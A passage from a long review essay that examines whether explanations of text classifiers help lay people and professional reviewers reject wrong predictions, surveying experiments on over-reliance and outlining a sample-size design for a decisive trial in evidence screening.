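With enough concepts, the model can therefore learn almost any weights *W* that an ordinary linear classifier could, whatever the concepts are called. Adding a non-linear step between the vector and the concepts prevents the two linear steps from collapsing into one. A text bottleneck with two linear steps would have the same flaw, and replacing its concepts with nonsense would be an easy way to test for it.

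Leakage and accuracy are linked because a list of concepts rarely contains everything that helps to predict the label. If a bottleneck limited to McMaster's criteria were four points less accurate than an ordinary encoder, the difference would come from information outside those criteria. The developer could add concepts to cover that information, which would keep the explanation faithful, but it is easier to let the information bypass the concepts.

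Some concept-based designs openly include a side channel, a set of unnamed numbers that feeds into the label alongside the concepts. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measured how often a model's prediction stayed the same when they switched this channel off. Models trained only for accuracy relied on it heavily, even on a task where the concepts contained all the necessary information. This reliance made them opaque too, which is part of why their accuracy was close to that of an opaque model.

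Penalising use of the side channel during training shifted most of one model's weight back to the named concepts on photographs of faces, and changed accuracy by only about 0.2 points. Debot and Marra tested only images, so the effect on accuracy for text is unknown. A vendor who offers an evidence service a concept bottleneck and claims no loss of accuracy should be able to show how accurate it is with any side channel switched off.

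## Do explanations help people tell correct predictions from wrong ones?

Explanations improve decisions only if they make people better at choosing which labels to overrule. This is true whether the explanations come from a readable classifier or a separate method. Most experiments on this question have used lay participants, usually crowdworkers paid to do short online tasks.

Suppose people sort 100 messages into spam and not spam with the help of a model that is right about 80 of them. Without explanations, they accept 85% of the model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 92% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones. There are only two labels, so anyone who rejects a wrong answer gives the right one.

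| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 68 | 73.6 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 8 | 13 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 80 | 80.6 |

With the explanations, people accept 13 of the 20 wrong answers instead of 8. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, which measures how well they distinguish the two, has shrunk from 45 percentage points to 27. The explanations have mainly made people agree with the model more often, though they look harmless or even slightly useful if judged by total accuracy.

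Total accuracy goes up only because the model is usually right. If *p* is the share of answers the model gets right, the explanations add 0.07*p* to accuracy and subtract 0.25(1 − *p*). These effects cancel out when *p* is about 0.78. If the model were right half the time, the same change in behaviour would lower accuracy from 72.5% to 63.5%.

### Models that did better alone

Explanations that only increase agreement will seem to work if the model is much more accurate than the people using it. For example, Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, had crowdworkers spot fake hotel reviews with help from a word-count classifier that was 87% accurate. Unaided workers were right about 51% of the time, no better than chance.

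Lai and Tan found that highlighting the ten most heavily weighted words, without showing the model's predicted label, helped workers only slightly. Showing the label raised workers' accuracy by about 21% in relative terms, to roughly 62%. When workers were also told how accurate the model was, the total increase was about 46%, to roughly 75%. Showing the label with an explanation instead of the accuracy statement had a similar effect.

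*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) lists eight results of this kind, on tasks ranging from fake reviews to house prices. Explanations brought people closer to the model's performance, but in every case the model did better alone than the person and model together. Lai and Tan's team was right 74.6% of the time, about 12 points below the model alone. Their workers did trust correct predictions more than wrong ones, so they weren't accepting labels blindly. But when people are guessing and the model is 87% accurate, almost anything that makes them agree with it more often will improve their results.

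### A model as accurate as the participants

Bansal and colleagues wanted a test in which people couldn't do well just by copying the model. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law-school admission test. After screening, each condition had about 100 people, who each judged 50 reviews or answered 20 questions.

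The model was RoBERTa, fine-tuned for each task. The researchers chose items so that its accuracy was close to that of unaided people in pilot studies. The model classified 84% of the reviews correctly, compared with 87% for people on beer reviews and 85% on book reviews. It answered 65% of the law-school questions correctly, compared with 67% for people. On the reviews, participants earned an extra bonus only if their accuracy exceeded 90%, which they couldn't achieve by always following the model.

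Every assisted group saw the model's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was either highlighted words chosen by LIME or a phrase chosen by one of the researchers. For the law-school questions, it was a written argument of at most two sentences, which a researcher had prepared for both right and wrong answers. Some displays explained only the model's answer, and others explained its top two answers. An adaptive display added the second explanation only when the model's confidence was below a threshold, about 89% for the reviews.

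When people saw the model's confidence but no explanation, the human-model team was more accurate than either the model or unaided people on all three tasks. Researchers call this complementary performance. On beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time, the model 84% and the team 89%. When highlights for the model's answer were added, the team was right 88% of the time, which is not a statistically significant difference. No form of explanation significantly improved the team's accuracy over confidence alone in any task.

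Bansal and colleagues found that, on beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A pilot study had found the same pattern. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, as in the spam example.

Book reviews were an exception, because explaining the model's answer raised participants' accuracy by 5% on the items the model got wrong. Most people working alone had judged those items correctly, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed some obvious errors and learned to rely on the model less. Participants could learn this quickly because they got feedback after every item. People who find out months later that a label was wrong, or never find out, have less opportunity to learn it.

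The adaptive display made people agree with the model less often when its confidence was low, but didn't significantly improve their accuracy. When they doubted the model, they still had to find the right answer themselves, and they still had to notice the errors it made with high confidence. People liked the explanations written by researchers more, but these were no more effective. On beer reviews, 70% of people who saw the adaptive version of these explanations called the model's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only confidence.

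Some participants said the highlights helped them read faster, but this may also make wrong predictions harder to spot. If a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, someone who reads only the highlighted praise will miss the reason the model is wrong.

### Averages over hundreds of results

One study with three tasks isn't enough to answer the question. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They used Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means one group did better by half a standard deviation on average.

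Vaccaro and colleagues found that people assisted by AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). When people chose between fixed options, as they do when checking a classifier's label, the difference from the better of the two was −0.27. Showing explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to both.

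What mattered more was who did better alone. When people did, the team tended to beat both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI did, the team fell short of it, with a g of −0.54. One of the studies they include shows the contrast well, because it used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
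| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This should encourage institutions whose reviewers are better at the task than the classifier.

The finding on explanations is weaker than it looks because it comes from comparing experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. It is also based on overall performance, so an experiment with results like those from the spam task would count as showing almost no effect, even though people accepted many more wrong answers.

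The same researchers published a much larger synthesis, *AutoAnalysis*, in October 2026 (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the results. Again, people assisted by AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison.

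This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). Such a gain, which Lai and Tan also found, can come from agreeing more with a model that is usually right, so it doesn't necessarily reverse the earlier result. The analysis was exploratory and did not correct for the number of features tested, and experiments that used explanations may have differed in other ways. The synthesis excludes simple predictive models, so it is better evidence about chatbots than about a score from an encoder.

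### Putting the evidence within reach

Some recent experiments have given people better material for checking an answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 lay participants to assess eight factual claims. A language model had judged each claim true or false, and the researchers chose the claims so that it was right about half of them. Participants saw the model's verdict and certainty, and could open two evidence documents on the same screen. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty.

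| Group | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the verdicts, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. However, only 55% to 57% of participants who had an explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 83% of those who had none. Participants rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than no explanation.

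Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't necessarily cause over-reliance when people have the evidence. That is a fair reading, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show that the evidence prevented over-reliance. People still used more than a third of the wrong verdicts.

In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced quiz players competed in teams with AI partners. On bonus questions, each team agreed on its own answer, saw two AI answers with explanations and confidence figures, and then gave a final answer. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question.

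Gor and colleagues also compared which features of an explanation predicted that the AI's answer was correct and which predicted that people would choose it. Signs that the AI had understood the question and reasoned coherently predicted correctness well, but people were drawn more to quotations and to wording that resembled the question. Grounding in evidence was the only feature that ranked among the six best predictors of both. This correlation is encouraging, but the AI systems that cited clues may have been better in other ways. When teams revised an answer, the main reason was agreement between AI answers 54.8% of the time and an explanation only 4.4% of the time.

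Showing people more than one answer doesn't necessarily help them catch errors either. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but the 5.3-point rise on those it got wrong was not significant. No group saw the answers without explanations, so the explanations may not have caused the improvement.

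### Explanations as a sign of competence

One of several possible reasons for these results is that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the model is competent. If so, explanations should make people accept more of the model's answers, both right and wrong, and the content of the explanations should matter little.

This account fits well with Bansal and colleagues' results for beer reviews and law-school questions, and with Lai and Tan's finding that an explanation had about the same effect as a statement that the model was accurate. In another experiment, Lai and Tan found that people were more likely to trust the model when given an accuracy figure, even a low one.

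In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024), 136 participants judged a model's answers to questions about a source text, with several kinds of highlighting or written explanation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but participants who trusted the model more, or found its explanations more helpful, tended to do worse. Highlights from integrated gradients received the lowest ratings for helpfulness and trust, yet the people who saw them had the highest scores. The researchers had made the model wrong half the time, so distrust was bound to help. Still, the result shows that choosing an explanation method by asking people which one they like can be misleading.

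The results for book reviews and fact-checking don't fit this pattern. Explanations helped people when the model was wrong about book reviews, and they had no clear effect on reliance in fact-checking.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people decide, often without noticing, whether checking an answer is worth the effort. In simplified form, a person checks when

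chance that the model is wrong × loss from accepting a wrong answer > effort of checking

If the model is wrong 20% of the time, checking a prediction is worth up to 10 cents of effort when a mistake costs the person 50 cents, but only 0.2 cents when a mistake costs 1 cent. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier.

Five experiments with 731 participants tested this using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated model suggested an exit and, in most of the experiments, was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route drawn on the maze. When the exit was wrong, the route crossed a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the error.

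On small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to over-reliance. On the largest, 50-by-50 mazes, it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy. Routes written out as "left, up, right" contained the same information but were tedious to follow, and they didn't reduce over-reliance. When the drawn route changed colour after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. Paying people 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct maze also reduced over-reliance.

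The competence account can't explain these results by itself, because it predicts that a drawn route would make people accept more wrong exits. The effort account can also explain why highlights helped so little with beer reviews. People spent about 17 seconds on each review, so an explanation could save them little effort.

The two accounts are compatible. When checking is too much work, a confident-looking explanation may be enough to reassure people. The fact-checking experiment hints at this, since people with an explanation opened less of the evidence. But mazes are very different from text, and none of the text experiments above varied the effort of checking while keeping everything else the same.

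### Whether the explanation can settle the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. If a model answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that says so, the reader can verify the answer from that sentence alone. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights some praise, the reader still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may call the film terrible at the end.

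They classified 29 results by whether the explanation let people verify the model's prediction. In all five where it did, the person and model together did better than either alone. The team also did better than both in three of the other 24, including two of Bansal and colleagues' tasks, but in those three it did so without explanations too.

This pattern is striking, but the results were already known when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification. At least one of their classifications is also disputable. They count a quiz experiment as a success for the team, but an earlier paper they co-wrote with Bansal and colleagues lists it among the cases in which the model did better alone.

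The maze results fit this account if verification is a matter of degree, as Fok and Weld say. A written route lets people verify the answer as fully as a drawn one, but checking it takes more work. On the smallest mazes, though, the drawn route allowed complete verification and still didn't reduce over-reliance, presumably because people could solve those mazes easily. An explanation therefore has to save people effort as well as let them verify the answer. This may also be why highlights didn't help in the experiment by Pafla and colleagues, where people could find the answers directly in the source text.

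Fok and Weld also claim that faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. An explanation can point to a sentence that proves the answer even if it is unfaithful, and being faithful doesn't guarantee that it proves anything. For example, if a faithful explanation highlighted "usual care" in the knee-pain abstract, the reviewer would learn not to trust the score, but she would still have to assess the trial from scratch.

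They also object to defining appropriate reliance by whether each answer turns out to be right. If a model is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60%, accepting the model's answer is sensible even in the rare case when it is wrong. They would call reliance appropriate when the model is expected to do better than the person. This is a fairer way to judge one reviewer's decision, but it doesn't replace counting the wrong predictions people accept over many documents, because only that count shows whether an explanation helped people spot the errors.

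Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) go further in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, arguing that the field should stop trying to build trust through explanations computed after a prediction is made. They want qualified experts to test AI predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. Like London's proposal to rely on accuracy, such testing would help an institution choose a system but would not help a reviewer check a particular document.

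Explanations are probably more useful in document review than in most of the tasks in these experiments, because finding the one responsive paragraph in a forty-page report is slow but checking it is quick, as with the largest mazes. This advantage applies only to documents the classifier flags, as with the lawyers' snippets. For the knee-pain abstract, highlighting "randomly assigned" saves the reviewer almost no time, since she can read all three sentences in a few seconds. A link to the page of the full article that reports dropouts would save her much more.

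## What have trials with professional reviewers found?

The lay participants in those experiments did short tasks that were new to most of them. Professional reviewers know the material, often outperform the classifier on their own, and are accountable for their mistakes. Their skill may help them judge when to trust a model, but they may also need explanations less because they already know where to look.

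Few researchers have tested explanations of text classifiers with professional reviewers. Most of the studies are small because experts are hard to recruit, and several collected opinions instead of counting errors.

### Ratings from clinicians

Physicians use Epistemonikos, a non-profit database, to find medical evidence. Carvallo and colleagues built a browser extension for it that shows a classifier's label and probability for an article and highlights words in the abstract. The classifier was XLNet, a transformer similar to BERT, and the highlights came from the attention weights in its last layer. Five medical experts each rated how helpful the prediction and the highlights were, from 1 to 5, after each of 200 articles.

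The extension showed the weights as a darker background, as darker text, or as a bar under each word. The bars got the lowest ratings, averaging 1.57 to 1.75 depending on the type of article, even though people can usually compare lengths more precisely than shades. The reported averages for the two kinds of shading were between 2.03 and 2.58, still far below the probability's average of more than 4.

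On a standard workload questionnaire, the experts reported less mental demand with background shading than with plain text (37 against 46 out of 100), but slightly more frustration (30 against 28). With only five people and widely varying answers, these differences could easily be due to chance.

These ratings are opinions, and the study was poorly suited to measuring how much the experts relied on the model, because they probably saw few wrong labels. XLNet labelled about 97% of its test articles correctly, so if the experts' articles were similar, only about 30 of the 1,000 labels they saw were wrong.

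The low ratings may be partly due to attention weights, whose value as explanations researchers dispute. Hou and Wang (2025) compared them with three other kinds of explanation in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*. Their classifier, a BERT model adapted to medical language, read intensive-care admission notes and predicted whether the patient would die in hospital. They surveyed 32 clinicians, 78% of them nurses, who each saw one example of LIME highlights, attention highlights, similar past patients, and reasons written by GPT-4.

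Fifteen clinicians preferred the written reasons and 12 preferred LIME. Nobody ranked attention first, and 21 complained that its highlights, which included words like "of" and "with", had little to do with the outcome. Showing similar patients ranked last for practical use, although it raised clinicians' trust more than either kind of highlighting did. One participant said that highlights save time in a busy unit, while written reasons suit calmer settings.

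GPT-4 received the note and the predicted outcome, then generated three reasons for the prediction and three against it. The clinicians' favourite explanation was therefore not based on how the classifier reached its prediction. The reasons against a prediction might still help someone notice an error, but Hou and Wang didn't test this, and they had checked beforehand that none of the examples contained obvious mistakes.

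### Tagged posts for content moderators

The best behavioural evidence from professionals working with text comes from a study of 25 experienced Snapchat moderators. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) asked them to judge whether posts broke the platform's rules. Each moderator judged 2,400 posts, 800 in each of three settings. They saw only the post in one setting, the post and the text of the rule it supposedly broke in another, and the post with tags showing how its words related to the rules in the third. In a post comparing immigrants to parasites, for example, one tag would mark "immigrants" as the target and another would mark the rest as a dehumanising comparison.

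| Setting | Change in time per post | Moderators significantly faster | Moderators significantly slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post with rule text | +0.02 seconds | 5 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| Post with tags | −1.34 seconds | 9 of 25 | 3 of 25 |

The moderators took about 18 seconds per post, so the tags saved 7.4% of their time, or about 18 minutes in the four hours it takes to review 800 posts. The rule text had no effect on average, which is unsurprising because experienced moderators know the rules. In a survey afterwards, 80% said they had looked at the rule text only when in doubt, and 12% had ignored it. By contrast, 60% said they had used the tags consistently, and 84% preferred them to the other settings.

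The tags slowed down three moderators, all of whom had started with the tagged setting. Almost half of the moderators said that the posts differed from the ones they usually review, so they probably needed time to adjust at the start. Calabrese and colleagues varied the order of the settings between moderators, so this adjustment does not explain the average time saved.

They also planted errors in the two settings with explanations. In every setting, 10% of the posts broke no rule, but the display in these two settings presented them as violations. Another 10% did break a rule but came with a wrong explanation. Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly, overall or on either group of posts with planted errors.

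The result for the harmless posts is evidence about over-reliance. Each setting included 80 harmless posts, so the 25 moderators made about 2,000 judgements per setting in which agreeing with the display would have been a mistake. The tags gave them a specific but mistaken reason to agree, yet they didn't agree significantly more often than when they saw the post alone. This is more encouraging than the results of most of the lay experiments.

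A real tool may not do as well. People had written the original explanations, and the researchers had edited the planted errors by hand to make them believable. The best model at the time for producing such tags reached an F1 of only 53%. Calabrese and colleagues didn't use it because they wanted to measure how useful good explanations are. Even so, some moderators criticised the tags' accuracy.

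The accuracy figures also depend on labels from crowdworkers, which the researchers had adjusted to fit the platform's rules. Without explanations, the moderators agreed with these labels between 73% and 92% of the time. The moderator may have been right in some of the disagreements. A moderator who called every post a violation would have scored 90%, so overall accuracy is a weak test of skill here.

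Moderators said that they still had to read the whole post for context. They also said that in their regular work, they are most often unsure because of slang, unfamiliar symbols or missing cultural context. Tags can't explain the slang or symbols or supply the missing context, so they probably help mainly with posts that moderators already understand.

### Journalists and a simulated fact-checker

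In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) gave 27 journalists and 406 crowdworkers the same eight news items. Participants judged each item before and after seeing a truthfulness rating that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had set the ratings themselves and made two of the eight wrong.

One group of participants saw only the rating. A second group also saw highlighted passages and a note on how hard the text was to read, and a third saw a short written explanation. The researchers marked the highlights themselves and based the written explanations on the work of people at fact-checking websites. They describe these explanations as an idealised version of what a future system might produce.

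| | Alone | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 73% | 82% |
| Journalists | 88% | 89% |
| System | 75% | – |

The crowdworkers improved significantly, most of all with written explanations. The journalists' accuracy hardly changed, whichever version they used. With written explanations, the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant, but only ten journalists saw that version, so this doesn't show that the crowdworkers had become as accurate as the journalists.

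The average journalist got 88% of the eight items right, or about seven, which left only one to improve on, and the system helping them was less accurate than they were. A harder set of items might have given explanations more chance to help.

Both groups followed the system less often when its rating was wrong, and the journalists resisted the wrong ratings much better than the crowdworkers did. Schmitt and colleagues warn that the written explanations led to blind trust, especially among crowdworkers. The sample of journalists is too small to show whether the explanations had this effect on them. Each version had 8 to 10 journalists judging two wrong ratings, which makes 16 to 20 judgements, so a single changed answer would move the acceptance rate by five or six percentage points. The researchers had also chosen clearly true or false items for the wrong ratings, to make the errors easier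 to notice.

At the end of the experiment, journalists who saw explanations reported more trust in the system than those who saw only ratings. Their accuracy results provide no evidence that this extra trust was useful.

### Code suggestions for hospital notes

Easy-ICD, a Norwegian tool for clinical coders, suggests five to seven diagnosis codes for each hospital note. Most suggestions come from a BERT model trained on Swedish discharge summaries, and the rest from a simpler matching method. *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025) tested the tool with 15 coders, who coded ten long notes and then ten short ones. Nine had the tool only for the short notes, and six only for the long ones.

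On long notes, which averaged about 300 words, the tool was associated with a median saving of 123 seconds, or 46% of the usual time. On short notes, it made no significant difference to the time taken. Accuracy was 67% with the tool and 62% without it on long notes, and 70% and 60% on short ones, but neither difference was significant.

The 46% is probably too high. Chomutare and colleagues analysed the long and short notes separately, so each comparison is between different people, and the two groups were not alike. The notes were in Swedish, but most of the coders who coded the long notes without help were Norwegian.

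| | Group 1 (six Norwegians, three Swedes) | Group 2 (one Norwegian, five Swedes) |
|---|---|---|
| Long notes, median time | 270 seconds without the tool | 121.5 seconds with the tool |
| Short notes, median time | 119 seconds with the tool | 101.5 seconds without the tool |

Group 1 was slower both times, even though it had the tool for the short notes. If the tool saves the same share of time on all notes, these medians imply that it saves about 27% and that Group 1 took about 60% longer than Group 2 for other reasons. The tool may well help more with long notes, as Chomutare and colleagues expected, but with only 15 people, we can't distinguish that from a difference between the groups.

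An earlier study in Taiwan found almost the opposite pattern. In *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) gave eight hospital coders codes predicted by a BERT-based model. The coders' median F1 rose from 0.832 without the predictions to 0.922 with them, while their median time stayed at about 5 minutes 40 seconds. Six of the eight improved. All eight worked without the predictions first and then used them on different cases, so practice or easier cases may have contributed to the gain.

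Both studies compared coding with a tool to coding without one, so neither shows whether explanations help. Easy-ICD suggested only codes. Chen and colleagues had built a display that highlights the words behind a code, but they intended it for training new coders and gave the coders in the experiment only the codes. Any gains therefore came from the suggestions. To test explanations, a researcher would have to give some coders the same suggestions with the relevant sentence highlighted.

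Both studies also measured accuracy against a single senior coder's answers, although the senior coder in Easy-ICD could discuss difficult cases with a colleague. When professionals disagree about the right code, an assisted coder who agrees more often with the senior coder hasn't necessarily become more accurate.

### Indirect evidence from X-rays and patient measurements

Some of the most informative studies with clinicians don't involve text classifiers. They are only indirect evidence for document review, because a reader can check a sentence in ways that don't work for a shadow on a lung scan.

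Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, asked 85 doctors and medical students to interpret chest X-rays with the help of an AI system. All had some training in reading X-rays, but none specialised in it. Each saw 80 cases, and the system's suggested finding was right in 70% of them. For 20 cases they saw only the suggestion. For the other 60 they also saw a map of the image regions that influenced the suggestion, a written explanation, or both.

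Averaged over all cases, explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. But when the system's suggestion was wrong, participants with written explanations were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with maps and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. The group with only written explanations agreed with the system 67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

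Participants nevertheless liked the written explanations best. They thought the version with maps was 17% less accurate than the version with text, although both gave equally accurate suggestions. This should worry anyone choosing an explanation method based on Hou and Wang's survey, where clinicians also preferred written reasons.

Kayser and colleagues had three radiologists rate how much of each explanation was medically correct. When the system's suggestion was wrong but its explanation was largely correct, participants given written explanations were 10.1% more likely to agree with the system than those given no explanation. A poor explanation of a wrong suggestion could lead participants to suspect that something was wrong.

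Maps and text together worked best when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the suggestion, with accuracy 6.3 points higher than with no explanation. But a hospital can't select those cases in advance, because it would already have to know which suggestions were wrong. A more promising approach is to build systems whose explanations get visibly worse when the model is wrong.

Written explanations also slowed participants down, from 36 seconds per case to about 43. Snapchat's moderators saved time because the tags marked words they had to read anyway, whereas a written explanation gives people something extra to read.

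Two smaller studies used patient data such as age, heart rate and laboratory results. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians each saw predictions about whether ten patients with COVID-19 needed hospital care, and five of the ten predictions were wrong. The clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions on average, so they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones, even if they accepted every correct one.

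In this figure, "wrong" means different from what the hospital decided during the pandemic, and those decisions may not all have been right. The clinicians saw the correct predictions first, which may have built their trust. Every case came with explanations, so the study can't show whether they would have accepted fewer errors without them. The clinicians liked SHAP explanations best and found them simple.

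Attributions also did best in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, in which Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) surveyed 39 nurses and physicians. The model predicted whether a patient would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Participants rated attributions, counterfactuals and if-then rules as explanations of its predictions for five patients. They agreed more strongly that attributions increased their trust in the model (0.54 on a scale from −2 to +2) than that counterfactuals (0.37) or rules (0.30) did.

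The researchers had picked patients whom the model rated as high-risk, and an expert had confirmed that they looked high-risk. There were no obvious errors to catch, so trusting the model more did participants no harm. Brown and colleagues also asked participants to rank the five most important signs of risk before and after each explanation. On average, an explanation changed fewer than one of the five rankings. This shows that explanations can influence clinicians' thinking, but not whether they improve it. Brown and colleagues caution that in earlier studies explanations led to worse decisions when the prediction was wrong.

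### The studies compared

The table marks studies without text as indirect, and its last column covers over-reliance.

| Study | Participants | Material | Comparison | Main result | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carvallo and colleagues | 5 medical experts | Abstracts | Three kinds of highlighting, and none | Highlights rated about 1.6 to 2.6 out of 5, probability above 4 | Not reported |
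| Hou and Wang | 32 clinicians | Intensive-care notes | Four kinds of explanation | Written reasons preferred | Not measured |
| Calabrese and colleagues | 25 moderators | Short posts | Post alone, with rule text, with tags | Tags saved 7.4% of the time | No significant change |
| Schmitt and colleagues | 27 journalists | News items | Rating alone, with highlights, with written explanation | Accuracy 88% alone, 89% with the system | Fewer than crowdworkers, but too few cases to compare versions |
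| Chomutare and colleagues | 15 clinical coders | Discharge summaries | Suggestions, and none | 46% less time on long notes | Not reported |
| Chen and colleagues | 8 clinical coders | Discharge notes | Suggestions, and none | Median F1 up from 0.832 to 0.922 | Not reported |
| Kayser and colleagues | 85 doctors and medical students | X-rays (indirect) | Suggestion alone, with map, with text, with both | No overall difference in accuracy | More with text than with maps |
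| Bergomi and colleagues | 10 clinicians | Patient data (indirect) | Three kinds of explanation | SHAP preferred | At least 72% |
| Brown and colleagues | 39 nurses and physicians | Patient data (indirect) | Three kinds of explanation | Attributions raised trust most | Not measured |

Only three of the nine studies compared the model's output with and without an explanation. Carvallo and colleagues reported ratings instead of decisions, Schmitt and colleagues had at most ten journalists per version, and Kayser and colleagues used X-rays rather than text. No study in the table has tested whether explaining a text classifier's label changes how many wrong labels professionals accept, using enough professionals to tell.

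### What a decisive trial would need

An evidence service could test whether highlighted sentences help its reviewers screen articles by comparing four conditions: the article alone; the article with the classifier's label and score; the article with the label, score and highlighted sentences; and the article with the label, score and randomly highlighted sentences. Comparing the first two conditions would show the effect of the label and score without highlights. Comparing the last two would show whether the content of the highlights matters or whether any highlighting makes reviewers more inclined to agree with the classifier.

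The classifier, its errors and its explanations should all be real. Planted errors are convenient, but real ones tend to occur on unusual or badly written articles, where reviewers also struggle. The service should test the highlights for faithfulness first. Otherwise, if the highlights don't help reviewers, nobody will know whether explanations in general are useless or these ones were bad.

A trial's main results should be the percentage of correct labels that reviewers accept, the percentage of wrong labels they accept, and the time they spend per article. Several experts should determine the correct labels by reading the full article, without seeing the classifier's output.

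A trial also needs many more wrong labels than most of these studies had. Suppose reviewers accept 40% of wrong labels without highlights, and the service wants to be able to detect a fall to 30%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the number of wrong labels needed in each condition is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

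With p₁ = 0.4 and p₂ = 0.3, this gives 353 classifier errors per condition. The most accurate McMaster classifier was wrong 11.8% of the time, so reviewers would have to judge about 3,000 articles in each condition to see that many.

Even this number is too low, because the formula treats every judgement as independent. Some reviewers are more trusting than others, so one person's judgements tend to be alike. The standard correction multiplies the number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of wrong labels that each reviewer sees and ρ measures how alike one person's judgements are. With 20 wrong labels each and ρ = 0.1, the total rises to about 1,020 wrong labels, or 51 reviewers per condition reading 170 articles each. The trial needs far fewer people if every reviewer works in every condition, as the Snapchat moderators did, but the service would then have to vary the order of the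 conditions and use different articles in each.

A trial could save reading time by adding extra articles that the classifier got wrong. However, reviewers who find an error in every third article will soon become suspicious, and their behaviour may then be a poor guide to how they work when errors are rare. A modest increase in errors seems a reasonable compromise, provided the reviewers know how accurate the classifier is on the articles they will see.

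Reviewers should also work at their normal pace for several weeks. Someone who checks every highlight on the first morning may stop by the third week, and none of these studies lasted long enough to show whether this happens. The articles should be long enough that finding the evidence takes effort.

An organisation like McMaster could run the trial on old articles that the classifier never trained on, because its staff have already judged tens of thousands of articles from the full text. It would need to recruit reviewers who hadn't seen those articles, but their mistakes wouldn't affect any patient's treatment.

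## What else helps reviewers catch a classifier's errors?

Besides highlighted sentences, a service could use such a trial to test correcting the scores, having reviewers judge an article before they see its label, withholding the labels with the lowest confidence, or having someone read articles the classifier rejected.

Explanations alone may not help reviewers catch enough of a classifier's errors. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) reports that experts who worked with a model under time pressure were right on at most 28% of the items the model got wrong, whichever form of help they had. When the model and the expert were both wrong, they gave the same answer at least 80% of the time.

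### Calibrated scores

A reviewer who sees a score of 0.83 will probably read it as an 83% chance that the trial is sound. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a classifier's scores are from deserving that reading. It sorts the labels into bins by confidence, which is the score of the label the classifier chose, and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its labels that are right:

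ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

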